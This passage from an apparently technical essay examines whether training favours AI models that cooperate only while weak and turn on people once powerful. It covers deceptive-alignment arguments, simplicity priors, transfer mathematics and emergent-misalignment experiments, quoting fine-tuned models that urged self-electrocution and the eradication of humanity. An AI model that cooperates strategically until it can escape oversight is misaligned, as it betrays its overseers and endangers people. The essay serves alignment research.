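Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that this kind of reasoning would also prove that neural networks never learn anything general. They cite a network trained to add four-digit numbers on 992 examples. There are 100 million pairs of such numbers and 19,999 possible answers to each, so more than 10^430,000,000 functions agree with all 992 examples. Nearly all of these functions get almost every other pair wrong, yet the network learned to add pairs it had not seen.

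Networks can also represent functions that generalize badly. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to be almost perfect on their training data and no better than chance on other data. The weights of these networks were usually close to those of networks that generalized well. Belrose and Pope conclude that training does not pick at random among the solutions that fit, and they put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less. In replies to comments on the talk, Hubinger had roughly guessed 90 percent if developers keep scaling up reinforcement learning in complex environments without limit, and 30 percent for language models if those are the first route to transformative AI.

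The addition example refutes arguments that count every solution equally, but not those that weight solutions by length. Writing out 992 answers takes about 14 bits each, or 14,000 in all, while a program that adds takes perhaps a few hundred. The 2^−K prior therefore favors addition over a memorized list by a factor with more than 4,000 digits. Belrose and Pope also parody the simplicity argument by describing a network that memorizes its training data and gives a constant answer everywhere else, supposedly a simpler function than addition. The parody fails because it leaves out the bits needed to store the memorized list.

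According to one reply to Belrose and Pope, apparently by the safety researcher Steven Byrnes, counting and simplicity are equivalent. A specification that fixes fewer bits leaves more possibilities open. For example, one that stops after "the goal is" is shorter than one that goes on to name helpfulness, and the remaining bits can encode any of a huge number of goals.

Another commenter asked what counting solutions adds once they are weighted by simplicity. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000, almost every possible guess about its probability of heads is wrong, yet we can be confident that the probability is close to 0.6. A defender of the argument said that even after weighting, the solutions that generalize in unwanted ways vastly outweigh the others. The commenter then asked why that doesn't also rule out image classifiers, or assistants that follow instructions in languages absent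 from their instruction training. Nobody in the exchange calculated the weights for a real network, so the disagreement about AI goals remained unresolved.

Belrose and Pope also doubt that training would produce a separate slot for a goal, since specializing in the task at hand is usually more efficient than keeping machinery that could serve any goal. If there is no slot, Hubinger's sum of three lengths doesn't describe real networks. Their other argument is that networks prefer functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, while a schemer has to turn on people in response to a subtle cue. This would count against a gate that is an explicit rule with a sharp threshold. The argument is weaker against calculated cooperation, because a capable planner often changes course on small cues, as when one moved pawn changes the best reply in chess.

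### Short in which language?

The number of bits that a gate adds to a description depends on the programming language, and a ten-bit difference is easily small enough to disappear or change sign in another language. Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff induction* that any two universal languages can translate each other, so the lengths they assign differ by at most the length of a translator. That constant becomes unimportant as the data grows if the two languages are fixed, but for a single object it can be arbitrarily large, depending on which languages are chosen.

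Whether unconditional cooperation has the shorter description depends on the language. A language could have a basic word, "courtier", for someone who serves the king faithfully while weak and turns on him once strong. "Be a courtier" would then be as short as "be loyal". If the language also had no word for loyalty, the unconditional policy would need the longer description, "be a courtier, but don't turn on him". Sterkenburg observes that something is simple only relative to a way of assigning lengths, just as it is probable only relative to a probability distribution.

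For an AI about to be fine-tuned, the relevant language is the one its pretrained network provides. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) mentions a proposal of this kind by Ebtekar and colleagues, who favor programs that are short given all the information already available. Defining power from nothing, in terms of people and what they can prevent, might take many thousands of bits, but a pretrained model already has the concept. If it has about a million concepts, a label for any one of them takes at most 20 bits. A gate that makes cooperation depend on power might then need 20 bits for power, a few for a threshold, and up to 20 more for what to do once the threshold is crossed.

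Common concepts could take even fewer bits to specify. Carlsmith illustrates this with an imaginary database in which pleasure is entry 15 and the Japanese aesthetic idea of wabi-sabi is entry 125,355, so their addresses take about 4 and 17 bits. He adds that nobody has shown why a concept simple to represent should also be simple to point at.

Pretraining shortens the description of the intended goal as well as that of the gate, since "honest" and "helpful" are labels too. This weakens Hubinger's argument that cooperation takes a long description. Pretraining may even supply labels for whole characters, such as a loyal servant and a treacherous one. If those two labels are about the same length, the treacherous servant's gate adds no extra length. Which label is shorter would depend on how often each character appears in the kind of text that resembles an assistant's situation, and no general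 theorem about simplicity can settle that.

### Do trained networks prefer simple functions?

The theoretical case that they do rests partly on the Levin bound. Fill a network's weights with random numbers, and let P(f) be the chance that the network then computes the function f. According to the bound,

P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + c),

where c does not depend on f. Complicated functions must therefore be rare among random networks. Carlsmith, who had not studied the result in depth, suspected that it is nearly empty. Anyone who knows how the weights are drawn can give short codes to common functions and long codes to rare ones, and probability and simplicity will then agree by construction. He found the experiments more informative, because they measure simplicity separately.

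In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) studied networks with seven binary inputs and one binary output. Such a network has 128 possible input combinations and can compute any of 2^128 functions, about 3 × 10^38. The researchers drew random weights 100 million times and recorded which function each network computed. They measured a function's complexity by how well Lempel-Ziv, a standard compression method, shortened the list of its 128 outputs. The probability of drawing a function fell exponentially as its complexity rose.

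They also trained networks on half of the inputs and tested them on the other half. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the training half perfectly, and picking one at random does no better than chance on the test half. The trained networks did much better than chance when the target function was simple, but poorly when it was very complex. The function the networks learned most often was typically even simpler than the target. A learner with that tendency would be more likely to miss a condition in the target function than to add one.

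The most useful result for the dispute about counting is that even a very strong bias toward simple functions can be outweighed by the number of complex ones. Widening the spread of initial weights weakened the bias but still left the simplest functions about 10^25 times more probable than the average function. Complex functions dominated anyway, because the number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K, and the trained networks generalized worse. In the ordinary networks, the fall in probability with increasing complexity almost exactly cancelled the growth in the number of functions.

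These probabilities are for networks with random weights, whereas real networks learn by gradient descent. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, a preprint of the same study, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) cite a comparison across many data sets and network designs. In that comparison, gradient descent found each function roughly as often as one would by drawing weights at random and keeping only the networks that fit the data.

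Later work supports the general picture without making it much more precise. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) calls the skew toward simple functions a recurring theme of recent research on modern architectures. Musat proves that in looped transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly, the smallest weights that can compute a function grow in proportion to K divided by its logarithm. The theorem describes the smallest weights that exist, which training may not find. It also holds only in the limit of very complex functions, so it allows differences far larger than 10 bits. Musat also looked at very wide looped networks with randomly drawn weights. Either almost none had small weights or almost none ever produced an output, so the link between small weights and short programs did not carry over to these networks.

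The simplicity bias can also be too strong, and it depends on the network's design. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) reports that transformers are so strongly biased toward simple functions that researchers can construct noisy data sets from which transformers fail to learn. It also mentions that some networks with special activation functions are biased toward complex functions. Sterkenburg warns against treating the results of Mingard and colleagues as evidence of a universal bias toward simplicity. Those results show that certain networks behave roughly as one compression method would suggest, and it is not yet known for which kinds of data that is a good assumption.

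Two features of the experiments limit what we can learn from them about cooperation. The networks were tiny and had no pretraining, so they had no concepts for a gate to reuse. Lempel-Ziv compression also detects only repeated patterns in a list of outputs, not whether a long and varied list of actions follows from one short goal. It would give a high complexity score to the kind of policy Hubinger has in mind, even if a very short program could produce it.

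### What if the route matters?

Comparing finished policies by length makes sense if training reaches roughly the same simple solution regardless of the path it takes. Hubinger calls this low path dependence. Evidence for it includes "grokking", in which a network trained on arithmetic shows no progress for a long time and then learns the exact algorithm. Gradient descent and random sampling also tend to find similar solutions. Under high path dependence, similar training runs produce very different models. For example, copies of the language model BERT with the same fine-tuning sometimes performed very differently on related tasks, and in reinforcement learning the same set-up may succeed on one run and fail on the next. Hubinger leaned slightly toward low path dependence but considered both plausible.

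If the path that training takes affects the result, the most likely policy is the one that gradient descent can reach through steps that each improve reward substantially. Hubinger thinks that this favors deception too. In his account, an AI first picks up crude proxies for what its trainers want, and then learns about the world, including its own training. Correcting the proxies one by one would be slow, but turning one into a long-term goal, such as collecting gold coins forever, takes a single short step. The AI then sees that pleasing its trainers serves this goal, and uses everything it knows about them to do so. Its behavior is now as good as its knowledge allows, and reward no longer pushes the goal in any direction.

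Kirk doubted that the step is so short. An AI can't pursue a long-term goal until it can plan that far ahead, and some proxies make no sense as long-term goals. "Start wrapping up the task", for instance, is useful only near the end of an episode. He also thought that an AI that was learning what its trainers want could just as easily adopt what they want as its goal.

The order in which language models learn seems to favor Kirk. Hubinger himself guessed that pretraining alone would not make a model deceptive, because predicting text is such a simple objective. He worried more about later training toward something complicated, like human approval. But by then the model already has concepts of honesty and of following instructions, and gradient descent can use them from the start of fine-tuning, without needing a crude proxy that might later become a goal. If the model becomes cooperative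 this way first, any gate has to be added afterwards, and it earns no reward while the AI is weak. The gated policy would then be the unconditional one plus a gate, as the Kraft argument assumes.

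## What does gradient descent learn about power when power never varies?

If an AI is always weak during training, a gate that limits its cooperation to weak contexts adds no reward. Training can still change what the AI does when it is strong, because the weights that gradient descent changes to produce cooperation in weak contexts may also affect behavior in strong ones. How much cooperation carries over depends on how the network represents power and on its weights before training. We can work this out exactly for a model with only two weights.

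### Transfer in the smallest model

The model uses two numbers, called features, to describe each situation. One is a constant, which is always 1, and the other is power. The model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to get its log-odds of cooperating, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of cooperating to the chance of defecting. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a 50 percent chance of cooperating, 2 to 88 percent, 4 to 98 percent and −4 to 2 percent.

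Suppose that both weights start at zero and that the model trains only in the weak context, where cooperating is always the right answer. If p is its current chance of cooperating there, one step of gradient descent on the usual loss adds

η · (1 − p) · x_weak

to the weights, where x_weak is the list of features in the weak context and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps. The steps get smaller as p approaches 1, but they always point the same way. Reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, multiplies each step by a further p and leaves its direction alone. After any amount of training, the weights are therefore some multiple a of x_weak.

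The log-odds are then a · (x_weak · x_weak) in the weak context and a · (x_strong · x_weak) in the strong one, where the dot between two lists means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. Dividing the second by the first gives the *transfer*, the strength with which a behavior trained in one context appears in a context that was never trained:

transfer = (x_strong · x_weak) / (x_weak · x_weak).

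| How the network codes power | Weak features | Strong features | Transfer | Cooperation when strong, once it is 98% when weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 when weak, 1 when strong | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 | 98% |
| 1 when weak, 0 when strong | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 1/2 | 88% |
| −1 when weak, +1 when strong | (1, −1) | (1, 1) | 0 | 50% |
| −1 when weak, +1 when strong, beside nine shared features | nine 1s, then −1 | nine 1s, then +1 | 0.8 | 96% |

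In the first row, the power feature is zero throughout training, so its weight never changes and the constant alone produces cooperation. In the second row, the feature detects dependence. It is on in every training episode and accounts for half of the learned cooperation, which disappears when the AI is no longer dependent. In the third row, the constant and the power feature also contribute equally during training, but the feature changes sign when the AI becomes strong, so the two contributions cancel.

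The first three rows contain the same information and differ only in which numbers stand for weak and strong. A network could represent the same policies with any of them. Which solution is simplest therefore depends on how the network represents power, much as description length depends on the choice of language.

The fourth row is probably more realistic, because two situations usually have a lot in common. If every feature is either +1 or −1, transfer equals the number of features that stay the same minus the number that flip, divided by the total. The invoices, the bank and the language of its instructions stay the same when the accounts assistant gains sole control of the payments. If 3 features in 100 flipped, transfer would be 0.94. An AI that had escaped its developer's servers would be in a much less familiar situation, and transfer would fall to zero if half of the features flipped.

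With zero transfer, as in the third row, the model picks at random when strong rather than systematically defecting, because training hasn't pushed it toward either action in that situation. The formula allows negative transfer, but only if the two situations are more opposite than alike. For example, with a constant of 1 and a power feature of −2 or +2, transfer is −0.6, and a model that cooperates 98 percent of the time when weak does so only 8 percent of the time when strong. Without negative transfer, systematic defection in this model has to come from another source, such as pretraining or episodes that reward defection.

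### The smallest weights that fit

Gradient descent from zero finds the weights with the smallest parameter norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) that produce the trained behavior, even though the loss has no term that favors small weights. Any other weights that give the same log-odds in the weak context differ from the learned weights, a · x_weak, by a vector perpendicular to x_weak, so by Pythagoras's theorem their norm is larger.

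This minimum-norm bias favors unconditional cooperation under one coding of power and is neutral under another. In this example, both policies have log-odds of 4 for cooperating when weak, and the gated policy has log-odds of −4 when strong. If power is coded as 0 for weak and 1 for strong, the unconditional policy needs (bias, power) weights of (4, 0), with a norm of 4, while the gated policy needs (4, −8), with a norm of about 8.9. If power is coded as −1 for weak and +1 for strong, the unconditional policy still needs (4, 0), but the gated policy needs (0, −4), which also has a norm of 4. The smallest weights that fit the weak cases are then (2, −2), halfway between the two policies, and they give log-odds of 0 when strong, so the model is indifferent there.

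The loss in these examples never reaches zero, so the weights keep growing and only their direction can settle. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, credit Soudry and colleagues with first proving, in 2018, that gradient descent in linear models settles on the direction with the largest margin. The margin is the lowest score the model gives the correct answer on any training example, after scaling the weights to a fixed size. Maximizing it is equivalent to finding the smallest weights that give the correct answer at least a certain score on every example. Later work extended a weaker form of the result to homogeneous networks, in which doubling all the weights multiplies the output by a fixed factor.

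The margin that training maximizes depends on the optimizer, which turns gradients into steps. Developers of language models almost always use variants of Adam, which divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradients. Gronich and Vardi prove that a slightly idealized form of Adam tends toward the largest margin, where a network's size is measured by its single largest weight.

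The choice of optimizer matters if the power feature is tiny in training but not quite zero. Suppose the features are a constant and power, with values (1, −0.1) for the weak and (1, 1) for the strong. Plain gradient descent hardly moves the power weight, and transfer is 0.89. Adam rescales each weight's updates, so it lowers the power weight as fast as it raises the constant's weight, and transfer is zero. With nine shared features instead of one, transfer under Adam rises to 0.88.

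### A power weight left over from pretraining

Language models start fine-tuning with weights learned in pretraining. Suppose pretraining left the small model with a weight of 0 on the constant and −3 on power, perhaps because the powerful characters in its training text often turned on people. Power is coded as 0 when the model is weak and 1 when it is strong, the coding that gave perfect transfer. Fine-tuning raises the weight on the constant.

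| Weight on the constant | Cooperation when weak | Cooperation when strong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (before fine-tuning) | 50% | 5% |
| 2 | 88% | 27% |
| 3 | 95% | 50% |
| 5 | 99% | 88% |

The power weight stays at −3 in every row of the table because its gradient is multiplied by a feature that is always zero. When the constant is 2, the model usually cooperates when weak and usually defects when strong. Fine-tuning did not create this gate, and the gradient did not push to remove it. The argument that a gate earns no reward in training therefore applies only to gates that training would have to create. The leftover weight could equally well be +3, and the model would then cooperate more when strong than when weak.

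The same rule applies to any coding. Fine-tuning changes the log-odds in the strong context by the transfer times the change in the weak context:

new log-odds when strong = old log-odds when strong + transfer · (change in log-odds when weak).

Pretraining matters most for how a model behaves when strong if little of what it learns when weak transfers. For example, if a model's log-odds of cooperating when strong start at −3 and training raises its log-odds when weak by 5, it will cooperate when strong 88 percent of the time with a transfer of 1, 73 percent with 0.8, 38 percent with 0.5, and 5 percent with 0.

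Raising the constant from 2 to 5 improves the behavior that developers can see by only 11 percentage points, but it improves cooperation when strong by 61. Continuing to train after the AI already behaves well could therefore be worthwhile, but progress is slow because each step is proportional to the remaining chance of defecting. With small steps, the time needed to raise the constant from zero to c is proportional to c + e^c − 1, so reaching 5 takes about 18 times as long as reaching 2. The constant grows without limit, so it would eventually outweigh any leftover power weight. But if that weight were −10, reaching a 50 percent chance of cooperating when strong would take about 2,600 times as long as reaching 88 percent when weak.

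Later training on something else can undo the gain. If the constant fell from 5 back to 2, cooperation when weak would drop only to 88 percent, but cooperation when strong would drop to 27 percent. A model's performance just after training is a poor guide to how well the result will last. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, trained small language models on music data until they reached nearly the same loss, then fine-tuned them on chemistry. The models that had seen some of the music data during pretraining forgot less of it.

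### How slowly weight decay erases an unused gate

Developers usually add weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The gradient keeps rebuilding the constant, because cooperation depends on it, but nothing rebuilds the power weight. In AdamW, the version of Adam with weight decay, a weight that gets no gradient is multiplied by (1 − ηλ) at every step, where λ is the strength of the decay. After t steps, the leftover weight is about

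−3 · e^(−ηλt).

According to *Straight to Zero* (2025), a study of learning-rate schedules, the weight decay λ is typically 0.1 in language model training, and AdamW averages its updates over roughly 1/(ηλ) steps, where η is the learning rate. Feng and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00005 in some of their fine-tuning experiments, which makes 1/(ηλ) 200,000 steps. After 10,000 steps at those settings, the power weight has gone from −3 to −2.85, and with a constant of 2 the model cooperates 30 percent of the time when strong, up from 27 percent. Developers have little reason to choose a stronger decay, since *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) found that tuning it had a minimal and noisy effect on the loss. That paper puts the usual value in comparable work at around 0.05, which would make the power weight shrink half as fast.

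Training long enough with weight decay would erase the leftover weight and return the model to the minimum-norm solution. But when power is coded as −1 or +1, that solution is indifferent between cooperating and defecting, so weight decay removes an existing tendency to defect without necessarily replacing it with cooperation.

Some fine-tuning methods pull the weights toward their pretrained values instead of toward zero. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a penalty on the squared distance from the pretrained weights, which is the same as ordinary weight decay only if those weights are zero. Such a penalty would hold the power weight at −3 indefinitely and limit how far the constant could rise. A developer who used it to keep a model from forgetting useful skills would also preserve any gate that came with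 them.

Experiments with real networks also show that unused structure can last a long time. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, pretrained small transformers on sequences from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only some of its rules (half, in the main case). The models soon stopped producing the omitted rules, but for orders of magnitude more steps they could still interpret those rules in their input and use them to predict what came next. A transformer pretrained on two languages and fine-tuned on one behaved similarly.

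The models eventually forgot because noise in the updates slowly moved the weights. Weight decay made this happen sooner, and a pull toward the pretrained weights delayed or prevented it. Halving the learning rate should double the time before a model stops producing the deleted rules, but quadruple the time before it can no longer interpret them. Fine-tuning at a low learning rate would therefore preserve unused structure especially well. A gate might last even longer, because training in weak contexts doesn't discourage defection when the model is strong, whereas the fine-tuning data in this experiment did discourage the models from producing the deleted rules.

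Other evidence suggests that the 200,000-step estimate is too pessimistic. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) varied the size of the random starting weights in image classifiers. With plain small-batch gradient descent and a low learning rate, accuracy on new images ranged from 58.6 to 85.0 percent depending on the starting size, even though every version fit at least 99.5 percent of its training images. Extending training to 5,000 passes through the data hardly helped. With Adam, the range was only 4.3 percentage points. These runs had no weight decay, so Adam evidently overwrites some traces of the starting weights without it. However, those traces were only the scale of random numbers, and the runs used a learning rate 20 times the one in the estimate. A disposition learned from trillions of words may be harder to overwrite.

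### Does the formula apply to a real language model?

A deep network isn't a weighted sum of fixed features. For small changes to its weights, though, it behaves almost like one. If θ₀ stands for the pretrained weights and θ for the current ones, then

f(θ) ≈ f(θ₀) + ∇f(θ₀) · (θ − θ₀),

where f is the log-odds of cooperating in a given situation, and ∇f(θ₀) lists how sensitive f is to each weight. Those sensitivities take the place of the features. The first term is the behavior that pretraining left behind, like the −3 in the small model. The dot product of the sensitivities in two situations is known as the neural tangent kernel, K, and the transfer formula becomes K(strong, weak) / K(weak, weak).

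Rahimi Afzal and colleagues prove that a pull toward the pretrained weights keeps fine-tuning close to this linear approximation. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022) tested the approximation on 14 language tasks and found that it often held when the input included a meaningful prompt, though the supporting theory covers only the early part of training with Adam. A weaker assumption may be enough, namely that the relative influence of one input on another stays roughly stable during fine-tuning. As evidence for this stability, *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) cites Ren and Sutherland's *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies how learning one example changes a model's predictions on others.

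Researchers could therefore estimate transfer before fine-tuning by comparing a model's sensitivities on two prompts that describe the same task, one with a human who can intervene and one without. For Adam, they would have to adjust the formula because it rescales its steps.

The approximation fails when training changes the features themselves. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two regimes in diagonal linear networks, simplified networks in which each feature passes through its own chain of weights. In the "lazy" regime, the features stay fixed and training finds the solution with the smallest sum of squares. Small starting weights produce the "rich" regime, in which training minimizes the sum of absolute values and so finds a sparse solution that uses few features. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient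 Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (Bartolomaeus and Rauhut, 2026) extends the result for the rich regime from an idealized continuous process to the separate steps of actual training, for any number of layers.

A preference for sparse solutions can produce an opportunist even when power is only one feature among many. Suppose there are nine shared features with value 1 and a power feature with value −2 when the model is weak and +2 when it is strong. The lazy solution spreads the credit over all ten features, so transfer is 5/13, or about 0.38, and a model that cooperates 98 percent of the time when weak does so 82 percent of the time when strong. The sparse solution puts all the credit on power, the strongest feature, so transfer is −1 and cooperation when strong falls to 2 percent. If one of the shared features had been the strongest, transfer would have been 1.

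*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports similar all-or-nothing behavior in an experiment with ordinary networks. When several features could each predict the answer perfectly, the networks relied only on the simplest one. If the simplest cue in an AI's training is an on-screen request for approval, the AI's cooperation might depend on that request alone.

Pretraining affects which feature a network ends up using. *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) points out that much of the theory assumes small starting weights that carry no information. In the analysis by Anguita and colleagues, pretraining can make the features that mattered most in the pretraining task easier for fine-tuning to use. A network that had learned to rely heavily on who holds power would then be more likely to tie its cooperation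 to power, even if it had no tendency to defect when fine-tuning began.

### Learning simple functions first

Networks also tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones, which should count against a gate. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) measures simplicity by the number of units a function requires, where a unit may be a hidden neuron or, in a transformer, an attention head. The loss stays flat for a while, drops quickly as the network starts using one or a few more units, and then levels off again. If power didn't vary, the network would never start using a gate that needed its own unit, because doing so would not reduce the loss.

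This pattern depends on the starting weights and the optimizer. Networks with large random starting weights generally don't show it, and a pretrained network already has many units in use, some of which may track power. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) finds that an idealized version of Muon, a newer alternative to Adam, learns the parts of a solution more evenly and loses this kind of simplicity bias. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for more research on training dynamics, raises the possibility that networks are biased toward the most frequent patterns in their data, and that simple patterns just happen to be frequent. In that case, the relative frequency of loyal and treacherous characters in the training text would matter more than the complexity of a gate.

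The two-weight model supports part of Belrose and Pope's argument that networks resist abrupt changes in behavior. The gap in log-odds between the two contexts can't exceed the norm of the weights times the distance between the two lists of features, so a large change in behavior between similar situations requires large weights. But this distance is between the network's internal features, and the accounts assistant's handover might change those features a lot while changing only one line of text. A commenter on an introductory AISafety.info post that cites the argument similarly objected that it is unclear how to judge whether a high-level behavior like deception is "low-frequency", meaning that it changes only gradually with the input.

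Reinforcement learning has its own biases, which can favor quick reasoning even when the reward doesn't. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies a one-layer transformer that has to find the end of a chain of linked points. Only the final answer earns reward, so a model that moves back and forth before arriving can score as well as one that goes straight there. The paper proves that training still produces the direct route, provided enough training examples start near the end of the chain. If these easy examples become too rare, learning becomes infeasible as the chains get longer.

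That result gives some support to the idea that training selects against the extra reasoning in calculated cooperation, even without a time limit. The support is limited because wandering along a chain doesn't help with the task, whereas much of the reasoning behind calculated cooperation also helps the AI plan its work.

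## Do language models learn a general behavior more easily than a restricted one?

Fine-tuning experiments suggest that language models often learn a general behavior more easily than a restricted one, at least when the restriction is a topic. Researchers train a chat model on one narrow kind of bad behavior and then ask it about other subjects. The training examples don't include those subjects, just as training a weak AI doesn't include examples of how it should behave once it is strong. If the model misbehaves on every subject, it has learned the general behavior.

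Models fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behavior often start to misbehave broadly, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes how Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code, after which it told users to electrocute themselves and argued for eradicating humanity. In the usual test, the model answers eight open questions, such as what it would do as world leader, and a second model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

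### Confining bad advice to medicine

In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) investigated why models don't learn only the narrow task. They fine-tuned a chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad advice in about 60 percent of its answers to medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40 percent of general questions. Both "give harmful answers" and "give harmful answers about medicine" fit the training data, and the model learned something closer to the first.

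To get the second, the team had to penalize changes outside medicine directly. They used the KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. If the fine-tuned model gives the next word w a probability p(w), and the original model gives it q(w), a common form of the divergence is the sum over all words of

p(w) · ln(p(w) / q(w)).

Suppose there are only two possible words and the original model gives them 90 and 10 percent. The divergence is 0 if the fine-tuned model does the same, 0.51 if it gives them 50 percent each, and 1.76 if it swaps the two figures. GPT-4o turned each medical example into a similar one about another subject, such as finance, and training then minimized

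loss on bad medical advice + λ · KL divergence on the other subjects,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

With a strong penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65 percent of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. The network could therefore represent the restricted behavior, although ordinary training hadn't produced it. With a weaker penalty, some models also seemed to have no general misalignment, but it appeared when the researchers scaled up the weights that fine-tuning had added. Those models had learned the general behavior, but too weakly for it to show in their answers.

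The penalty has to cover the other subjects. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) applied a penalty to the harmful training data itself. In a model with 7 billion parameters, this reduced general misalignment from 19.75 to 1.58 percent, but also bad medical advice from 51.73 to 35.77 percent. Adding 5 percent of harmless general examples worked better, with general misalignment at 1.48 percent and bad medical advice at 52.35 percent. The team chose examples because deliberately misaligned models assigned their answers much lower probability than the original model did. Turner, Soligo and colleagues had little success with good advice on other subjects, but this result suggests that a few well-chosen examples can be enough to overcome the preference for the general behavior.

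### How the two solutions compare

Turner, Soligo and colleagues made each comparison with three kinds of small addition to the network, all at layer 24 of 48. One was a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the network's internal signals. The other two were low-rank adapters, of rank 1 and rank 32, which are small trainable matrices that work alongside the frozen original weights. A higher rank gives an adapter more room to learn something new. The steering vector is the same for every input, yet it could also learn the restricted behavior. The later layers must therefore have responded to it differently on medical questions, so the network already contained most of the mechanism needed to restrict the behavior to those questions.

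The researchers first compared loss at a given parameter norm by multiplying the trained weights by a range of factors and measuring the loss on the medical data. The narrow solution typically needed a larger norm to reach its lowest loss, and even then its loss was higher than the general solution's. A bias toward small weights would therefore favor the general solution, but so would its better fit to the training data. The two cooperation policies differ in this respect because, by definition, they fit the training data equally well.

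Next, they tested how well each solution withstood noise. They replaced the trained weights x with

x′ = √(1 − ε²) · x + ε · y,

where y is random and perpendicular to x, and ε sets the amount of noise. If y is as long as x, this changes the direction of the weights but not their norm. The narrow solution's performance deteriorated faster in all three set-ups.

Finally, the researchers removed the penalty from models that had learned the narrow solution and continued training them on the medical data. Both the steering vector and the adapters reverted to general misalignment. Adding the penalty to a generally misaligned model eventually makes its misalignment narrow. The researchers didn't find this surprising, because the penalty strongly discourages the general solution, whereas removing the penalty only lifts a restriction.

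A commenter objected that the two solutions came from different training processes. Adding a second term to a loss usually makes the first term worse, so the penalty alone might explain why the narrow model fit the medical data less well. This seriously weakens the comparison of losses. It also makes the reversion less surprising, because the best solution under a penalty is rarely the best one without it. Still, without the penalty, training moved to the general solution when it could have moved to a narrow one that fit the data better than before.

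Turner, Soligo and colleagues leave open why a network would have one compact direction for bad medical advice, bad politics and bad manners. Several commenters thought it came from pretraining, because a character in human writing who does one of these things is likely to do the others. The general solution also changed the model's answers to medical questions about twice as much as the narrow one did, measured by KL divergence. The researchers take this as a possible sign that misalignment is an unusually effective direction to push in.

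### The gate-misfire hypothesis

In the comments, Turner suggested why the general solution fits better even on medical questions. A model with the narrow behavior needs an "if medical" gate, and an imperfect gate will sometimes fail to recognize a medical question. The model then gives its usual good advice, which doesn't match the training answer. The standard loss for an answer is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the training answer, so the loss is very large when the model is confident in a different answer.

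Suppose a general model always gives the harmful answer a probability of 80 percent. A gated model gives it 90 percent when the gate works, but only 1 percent in the 5 percent of cases where the gate misfires. The gated model gives the harmful answer a higher average probability, about 86 percent, but its loss is also higher, at 0.33 compared with 0.22 for the general model. The gated model would have the lower loss only if its gate misfired on fewer than about 2.6 percent of questions.

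One commenter doubted that such a gate would misfire at all, because models are very good at recognizing medical questions and could treat doubtful cases as medical. Doing so would not lead them to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, such as saying they would invite Hitler to dinner. Another replied that the model might be unsure rather than wrong. Pain in the jaw could be a medical or a dental matter, and a model that is 95 percent sure it should give bad advice has to hedge a little. But multiplying the probability of the harmful answer by 0.95 adds only 0.05 to the loss, less than a quarter of what the misfires added in the example above. Nobody in the discussion had measured how often the gate misfires or how much the model hedges.

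The hypothesis also depends on the logarithm. If a model earned a reward of 1 for each harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the gated model in the example would earn 0.86 on average and the general model 0.80, so training would favor the gated one. But *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that emergent misalignment also appears under reinforcement learning. Heavily penalized misfires may contribute to the effect, but they probably aren't necessary for it.

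Another doubt is that GPT-4o wrote all the bad advice from a short prompt asking for harm that was subtle, narrow and plausible. A commenter was not surprised that a model could absorb a two-sentence instruction more easily than a longer one with a condition, though he would still have expected somewhat less spread. In his experience, changing a model's personality takes less data than teaching it an arbitrary condition, such as giving good answers only after a password. He added that some personalities are themselves conditional. For example, a model that games its training might cheat on hard problems and behave well on easy ones.

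### How robust is emergent misalignment?

The size of the effect varies enormously between models. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 data sets and measured eight kinds of bad behavior on subjects outside the training data. If r is the rate of a behavior before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards, their score is

(r′ − r) / (1 − r),

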